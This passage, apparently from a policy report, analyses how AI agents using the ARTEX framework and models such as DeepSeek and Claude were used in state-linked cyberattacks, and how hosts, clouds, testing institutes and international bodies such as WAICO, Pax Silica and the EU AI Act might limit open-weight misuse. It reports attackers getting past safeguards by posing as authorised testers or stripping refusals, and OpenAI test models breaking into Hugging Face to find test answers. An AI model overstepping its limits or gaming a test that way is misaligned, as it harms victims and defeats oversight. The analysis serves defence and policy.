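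The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got into nine organisations and installed a backdoor, a hidden way to return. It later put the number of compromised targets at about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that includes cases in which the company has only moderate confidence.

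CrowdStrike learned so much because the attackers were careless. The server they used to control ARTEX sometimes exposed its files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. It probably identified DeepSeek from those transcripts. It couldn't identify a second commercial model the group had used, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

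CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but its account has some outside support. It describes an intrusion at an unnamed Greek government body. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has said that a known Chinese group attacked the country's foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*.

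### What the model added

The model mainly added speed and breadth. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, so the attackers weren't necessarily 37 times more productive. But the agents could try several routes into a network at once and switch when one failed. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that this lets one operator handle more targets than they could by hand.

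Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) notes that the techniques were familiar. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important moments. In the Greek case, the operator gave an agent a 2022 file of digital keys that the victim had apparently never replaced, and the agent used them to read officials' email. Replacing the keys would have closed that route to both human and AI attackers.

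In an earlier, less successful case, which researchers at Palo Alto Networks described in July 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker gave a DeepSeek-based agent instructions over a messaging app and let it choose targets. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that all of the agent's attacks failed, while three of the hacker's manual ones succeeded. But the agent took only minutes to complete a search for targets that the researchers thought would take a person hundreds of hours.

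Vapor Panda had better software, a more experienced operator and stolen material to start from, so the difference between the two campaigns does not show that DeepSeek's models became much more dangerous.

One case may go beyond familiar techniques. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns organisations about security flaws, said that an AI agent using ARTEX broke into the institute's network in September. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent took 12 minutes to gain full control of a system and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The account doesn't identify the model. The institute believes the agent acted autonomously. However, a Google researcher responding to the Vapor Panda campaign said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

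### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

The coverage of CrowdStrike's report doesn't establish where Vapor Panda's DeepSeek model ran. ARTEX can use any service with the same programming interface as OpenAI's. The usual programs for running a model privately also offer that interface, so the attack software works the same way whether the model runs privately or on a provider's service.

Money would have given the group little reason to avoid a hosted service. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI has estimated the cost of a simulated network attack that uses 100 million tokens, at developers' advertised prices. Multiplying by 14 gives a rough idea of the bill:

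| Model | AISI's cost for 100 million tokens | Same rate for 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about $17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | about $640 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | about $1,200 |

The bill depends on which DeepSeek version the group used and how much text the agents wrote, but it was probably trivial for a spying operation. Secrecy would be a better reason than saving money to run the model privately.

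Other evidence shows that some attackers do use hosted services. Amazon set up decoy servers that recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign it saw, attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI services, then used them to run models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The clearest sign that attackers run models privately comes from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, which described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security reports that the model was on the attackers' own server but doesn't name it.

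The FBI warned about the program ARTEX on 13 November. It found that Chinese models were the most common in attackers' copies of the program, and that DeepSeek's light Flash models dominated. It attributed their popularity to ability, low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails" when the user describes the work as penetration testing. All three would also attract hackers to a closed model. Open weights would matter more if DeepSeek tightened controls on its own service, because attackers could move to a copy it doesn't control.

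Attackers have also used closed models in several cases. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, mentions an earlier campaign in four countries that combined DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code. A hacker who attacked South Korean financial institutions used Claude agents with ARTEX. The FBI says those attacks exposed personal information on about 67,000 people.

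On 5 December the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Bloomberg, reported that American officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database. The agencies haven't officially confirmed China's involvement, and the report doesn't name a model.

### Repositories and the tracing of copies

Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, such as a copy with its safeguards stripped out, and suspend the account that posted it. Its staff can see who uploads a file and which accounts or internet addresses download it. They can't see what anyone does with it afterwards, and a user with private hardware can keep running the model without returning to the site.

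ARTEX shows that late removal achieves little. Its developer withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the program continued to spread through copies and a commercial version. Vapor Panda started using it nine days after the withdrawal. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

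A very large model is harder to share than a program. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, so few people will keep a spare copy or post one elsewhere. Removing K3 from Hugging Face would therefore inconvenience casual users more than removing a small model would, but an organised group would need only one copy to keep using it.

Repositories can also help trace derivatives. Developers often name the base model when they upload a derivative, so researchers can count the many derivatives of Qwen. If a developer hides the origin, researchers can compare the weights and vocabulary with those of known models, as Korean developers did in the dispute over Upstage's Solar Open.

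Tracing helps most when someone finds a flaw in a base model and needs to warn the companies that built on it, and it helps much less in catching attackers. A private derivative never appears on a public site, and its victims see the commands arriving on their network but not the model's weights. CrowdStrike had the agents' transcripts and still couldn't name Vapor Panda's second model. Even correctly identifying the model an attacker started from doesn't identify the attacker, since thousands of other people may have the same file.

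### Hosting companies

The company that hosts a model can see more of an attack than anyone except the attacker. DeepSeek can examine requests to its own service, and a cloud company that sells access to DeepSeek's weights can examine the requests it receives. Either can look for an account that reads a billion tokens while issuing attack commands, then block the requests or close the account.

The main difficulty is telling attackers from people paid to test security, whose requests look much the same. CrowdStrike found four other groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models in attacks between May and August. They often got past safeguards by presenting the work as authorised testing. A host could ask for proof of permission before allowing such work, but this would slow honest testers and push some of them to a less careful competitor.

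When an attacker uses stolen keys, the account's owner looks responsible for the attack, but may notice the misuse because the bill rises. An attacker who loses access can connect ARTEX to another provider. Hosts could make this harder by warning each other about accounts used in attacks.

Monitoring by hosts does not cover models run on private hardware. It also conflicts with the wishes of many customers, who choose open weights partly to keep their text away from outsiders. A host that promises not to store or read requests will have few records to give investigators.

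### Cloud and chip providers

Someone who rents chips and installs a downloaded model deals with a cloud provider instead of a model host. The provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and where their network traffic goes, but it usually doesn't read the text on the rented machines. It can shut down a server used to attack others, and its payment records may help police find the customer.

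The customer checks in the November US chip rule wouldn't flag such a customer, because one server able to run Kimi K3 is far below the rule's threshold.

Governments could require cloud companies to verify the identity of everyone who rents a server of that size. This would catch few careful attackers in advance, since they can use front companies or stolen accounts, but it would make rented servers less attractive to them and give investigators a record. A user who owns the hardware avoids these checks, and the seller of a single graphics card has no reason to ask what it is for.

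### Victims and public warnings

An attacker can hide a model by running it on private hardware but still has to interact with the victim's systems, so victims' records are the most useful evidence about such a model.

For now, AI agents leave a lot of evidence. Microsoft saw another group linked to China, which it calls Storm-0940, make more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts during one attack, at up to 2,900 a minute. The ARTEX AI framework doesn't conceal its activity by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that attack tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The Centre also warned that future tools might be quieter.

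An attack's noise helps defenders only if they respond quickly. Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An organisation that reviews its records the next morning will discover such an attack too late to prevent it.

Victims also seldom learn which model their attackers used. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks found out because the attackers left servers exposed, and researchers studying the Korean attacks found open folders containing Claude session records. The public evidence therefore comes disproportionately from careless attackers, and a group that runs a model privately and secures its server could be missing from it.

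CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. Part of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for. A shared system for reporting incidents would give a better picture if victims recorded the attack software, any evidence of which model was used, and whether it ran on a hosted service. Many victims would be unable to provide the last two.

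### Repeated testing by public institutes

AISI, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute can keep testing a model's capabilities after release, but these tests don't show who is using it. AISI planned to retest Kimi K3 after its weights were released, using the same tasks it had given other open models.

Testing a model once, at release, isn't enough, because the software around it also affects what it can do. ARTEX appeared in July, and its users could connect it to models that were already public. Institutes should therefore retest widely used open models when better attack software appears, including popular derivatives with their refusals removed.

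A private user who improves a model and keeps the result secret escapes this testing. Institutes can partly anticipate such improvements by retraining a copy of the model themselves, but a well-funded attacker may still find one the institutes missed.

### Who can afford to run a model privately

To run the largest open models, many people would still have to rent a server from a company that could notice what they were doing. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for a server running Kimi K3, and at that rate the 11 days of the Vapor Panda campaign would have cost about $17,000. A state or a successful criminal group could easily afford that, but a hobbyist could not afford to rent for long. Buying the server would avoid the provider, but the much higher initial cost would also rule out a hobbyist.

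This protection weakens as smaller models improve. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B beat the far larger K2 Horizon flagship at command-line work in IFM's comparison. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the Qwen model takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, though compressing a model this much can make it less accurate.

Models that fit on a single chip are still well behind the best open-weight models, so hardware limits what a lone attacker can do. But attackers don't always need the best models. The FBI found that they favoured DeepSeek's light models even though stronger ones were available, and much of what Vapor Panda did was ordinary hacking at high speed. For that kind of work, hardware may not be much of an obstacle within a few model generations.

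Chinese developers that reduce hacking abilities before release can slow this down, provided they do the same with their small models.

### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

Defenders can also benefit from models that nobody else monitors. The intruder that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one the company hadn't released. OpenAI had reduced their refusals so that it could test their hacking skills, and they were looking for the answers to the test.

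Hugging Face first tried hosted American models, including Claude Fable 5, but they were no help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to process more than 17,000 records left by the intruder, according to Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026).

GLM-5.2 was useful because it did the work while the attack data, including passwords, stayed inside Hugging Face. It wasn't chosen for superior ability. Accounts differ on whether it also helped to stop the attack. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Hugging Face's head of machine learning said the model helped the company contain the intrusion very quickly. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says the model was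 used for a review after the security team had contained the intrusion.

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues that strict safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can get capable models that lack them. The Hugging Face case supports his argument. But removing the safeguards for everyone would be a poor answer, because attackers already pose as defenders to get past them. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* proposes giving different users different levels of access. OpenAI did this after the attack by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

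Such programmes work best for organisations that join before they need help. They also leave the decision with an American company, and the June order on Anthropic showed that the US government can override it. A foreign ministry that has just discovered an intruder may also not want to send its records abroad.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. That is good advice for an organisation with the necessary chips and staff. A small hospital has neither, so a national cybersecurity agency could keep a model ready for it. The agency wouldn't have to train the model, but it would need to test it for hidden flaws and keep it isolated from the systems under attack.

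## Two international groupings: WAICO and Pax Silica

A cybersecurity agency can keep a model ready for its own country's hospitals, but it cannot control which weights a company abroad publishes next. Two new international groupings together include most of the governments whose companies and universities publish strong open-weight models, but neither has controlling those releases as a stated aim. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, seven months after the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains for chips, AI and minerals.

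### WAICO's members and promises

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) puts the total at 38 by 9 November, when China had just become the first member to ratify. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep working to get WAICO running, so the organisation was still being set up. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

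Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Any state can join, and Developing Telecoms reports that the agreement sets no conditions on a country's values or system of government.

WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China. WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and easier access to technology. It also plans to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the United Nations' work on AI.

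China made more specific promises at the conference where it launched WAICO. Over five years it will offer developing countries 5,000 training places and set up AI centres with the African Union, the Arab League and other regional bodies, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). These are China's own commitments, so a country may not need to join WAICO to benefit. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar belong to the Arab League.

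WAICO's texts treat open source as a means of development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists supporting an "open-source ecosystem" and harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. The organisation also aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI. These accounts of the agreement do not explain what a member should do if open source and safety conflict, for example when a company wants to publish a model that is good at hacking. Xi Jinping's speech at the launch also called for both openness and control without settling the matter.

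The Business Times' *Waico* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. Technical standards are the most plausible route. Most members have little AI industry, and a ministry that receives Chinese training and models may find it easiest to adopt Chinese standards too. SESEC considers it an open question whether this will happen.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

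Pax Silica is a looser arrangement based on a declaration that isn't legally binding. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan and Australia. The European Commission has also signed for the whole EU, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Members cooperate on investment, supply chains and export controls, and can take part in shared projects. They aim to depend less on strategic rivals, in practice mainly China.

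In June 2026, at Pax Silica's second summit, 35 countries and regions signed a broader "AI Opportunity Statement". Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* describes it as covering research, computing infrastructure, energy and critical minerals. The statement expresses a shared intention to work with the United States, but signing it doesn't by itself make a country a member of Pax Silica.

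Ten governments went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI technology and its supply chains. They promised to protect sensitive technologies from "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Officials at the accompanying meeting considered five proposed working groups, including one on "superintelligence security and resilience". WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

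The declaration's wording fits closed models and chip designs, which an adversary would have to steal or smuggle. It is harder to apply to open weights, because a hostile government can simply download them. A strict reading might therefore discourage members from publishing their most capable models. That could affect Abu Dhabi, whose university publishes K2, and Korea, if it builds the frontier model it has planned. But the wording reported in the press doesn't mention open weights, and a source familiar with the declaration warned Korea JoongAng Daily against reading too much into it.

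### The letter telling partners to choose

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. The letter said that participation in Pax Silica could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and urged countries to "choose deliberately". It didn't name China. A US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

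The State Department wouldn't comment on the leak, and Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out. There is still no public confirmation that the department sent it.

The immediate problem was Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both groupings. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan has good reasons to belong to both. It hopes for American investment and chips, and US export controls have already delayed its first supercomputer, but it also borders China and Russia.

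Chinese diplomats, by contrast, have invited almost everyone. Beijing asked the European Commission to join WAICO, and in November its ambassador in Washington extended the invitation to the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China risks little with these invitations, since neither is likely to accept soon, and they make the American letter look exclusive.

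### Where Korea and the Gulf states stand

South Korea was a founding member of Pax Silica. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, as did the UAE and Qatar. Saudi Arabia was not among the ten signatories. None of the four appears in SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members, where Oman is the only Gulf monarchy. According to Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*, Saudi Arabia does belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an older forum hosted by the OECD.

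Joining the American grouping is the sensible choice for a government that wants its own models. The United States controls the supply of Nvidia chips and can refuse them to a country it distrusts. China's main attraction is its open-weight models, which a Korean start-up can download whether or not Korea belongs to WAICO. A member of the American grouping can therefore keep using Qwen. The draft letter objected to membership of rival initiatives, and the published extracts don't mention the use of Chinese models.

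The Gulf states have the most to lose by choosing differently. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) predicts that their new data centres will be so closely aligned with American firms, commercially and technically, that they will extend America's own AI capacity.

Signing up with Washington doesn't guarantee access to chips, though. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department's rule on rented chips imposed the same licence requirement on Singapore as on three WAICO members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. The department seems to have cared more about where Chinese companies rent computing power than about which grouping a country joined.

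WAICO membership could become more valuable if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models. China's commerce ministry has promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among WAICO members, so a member might obtain an unpublished model that Korea could not get. For now that advantage is small, because Chinese developers still publish most of their strong models.

### What either body could do about a dangerous release

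To oversee open models, an international body would need a way to measure how dangerous they are and an agreed point at which developers should withhold the weights. It would also need reports of misuse after release and some influence over developers in non-member countries. The table compares WAICO and Pax Silica with two arrangements that already do part of this work.

| Arrangement | Testing | Limit on release | Incident reports | Models from outside |
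|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | None announced | None announced | No known duty | No known power |
| Pax Silica | None announced | None announced | No known duty | No known power |
| Network of public AI institutes | Joint exercises | None | No duty | Can test any published weights |
| EU AI Act | Developers must test the most capable models | No fixed limit | Required for the most capable models | Covers models offered in the EU |

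WAICO's Council could set up a working group on tests, and harmonising standards is already one of its functions. Pax Silica's proposed security group could do the same. But Pax Silica has no power over Moonshot or Alibaba, and WAICO has none over Nvidia or Amazon, which publish the strongest American weights. A limit that bound only one group's developers would leave users free to download a similar model from the other's.

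### Joint testing by public institutes

Public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU have more practical experience, though no treaty binds them. The United States convened the first meeting of their network in November 2024, with members including Britain, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Kenya. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Japan's institute found the same two years later, when it badly underrated GLM-5.3.

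China doesn't belong to the network, but that matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because any institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without the developer's permission. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3 even before its weights were released. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, so it could in principle share test methods between them.

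The institutes can provide a shared measurement, which governments need to agree on a limit, but they can't delay a release or make a developer fix anything.

### How far the EU's open-source exemption reaches

The EU AI Act goes furthest of these arrangements, because it is law and applies to foreign developers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The rules cover a company in Beijing that offers its weights for download in Europe.

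The Act exempts open models from some duties. A developer qualifies if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU or prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

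The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea's law and China's draft. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away.

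The lower threshold makes a large practical difference. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Kimi K3 would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

Developers of large models commonly train on about twice that much text, so K3 very probably counts as a systemic-risk model. Qwen3.8-Max very probably does too, since it would cross the threshold after about 18 trillion tokens. K-EXAONE, with 23 billion active parameters, would need about 72 trillion tokens to cross it, and K2 Horizon's flagship also falls well below it. The national models therefore mostly keep the exemption, while the largest Chinese models probably lose it.

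K3 would probably not qualify anyway. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or set limits based on the number of users, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

The Act sets no fixed level of danger at which a developer must withhold weights. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that won't remove copies from private machines. Incident reporting is also limited, because Moonshot can report only the misuse it learns about.

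The rules also barely cover people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, and a criminal wouldn't comply with those duties even if they applied.

### US-China talks in autumn 2026

None of these bodies includes both the United States and China, so an agreement between them would have to come from direct talks. On 26 September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI, which The Business Times describes as a pragmatic attempt to set up guardrails. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

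The Shenzhen talks seemed likely to involve more bargaining over technology than cooperation on risk. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that they would probably centre on a possible exchange of Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. The United States gathered its partners in San Francisco three days before the leaders met, and released its new chip rule the following day. Neither government has announced an agreed limit on publishing weights.

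In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a modest precedent by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither side wanted to hand that decision to AI, and it came with no inspections.

### Whether a release limit is possible

Competition is a serious obstacle to any general limit. A rule against publishing very capable weights would disadvantage China more than the United States, whose leading companies already keep their best models closed, and the Chinese government could reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to protect American sales. Mistrust over distillation and smuggled chips strengthens that suspicion.

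Hacking would be a particularly hard subject to start with. Both governments use it for espionage, and some of the attackers who have run Chinese models appear to work for China. The same abilities also help defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, so officials on each side would struggle to define a limit that they would want to follow themselves.

Preventing biological weapons is a better candidate for cooperation. Neither government would gain if a terrorist group could use a downloaded model to make a pathogen, and a disease released in one country could soon reach the other. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) proposes building international AI cooperation domain by domain, which would allow progress here without first settling the dispute over chips. Each government could test its own developers' models on an agreed set of biological tasks before release, and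 delay any model that gave a novice substantial help.

Compliance would be easier to verify than in most arms control agreements, since the other side could download a published model and run the tests. A developer that broke the agreement would probably be found out, unless the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. But by then the weights could not be recalled, so the agreement would work only if governments valued their reputation for keeping it.

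China could keep such a promise more easily than the United States could, because its government can already stop a release, while a US order to withhold weights might fail in court on free-speech grounds. The US government could still ask Nvidia, Amazon and the few other American companies that publish large models to test those models voluntarily.

A full release limit is unlikely while the two governments are arguing about chips and rare earths. An exchange of biological test results and early warnings about dangerous models would require much less of them. It would give both countries the same evidence about what a model can do before anyone can download it, though it wouldn't stop a release by itself. Korea and the UAE could join it without choosing between WAICO and Pax Silica, and would eventually need to if their own open models catch up.
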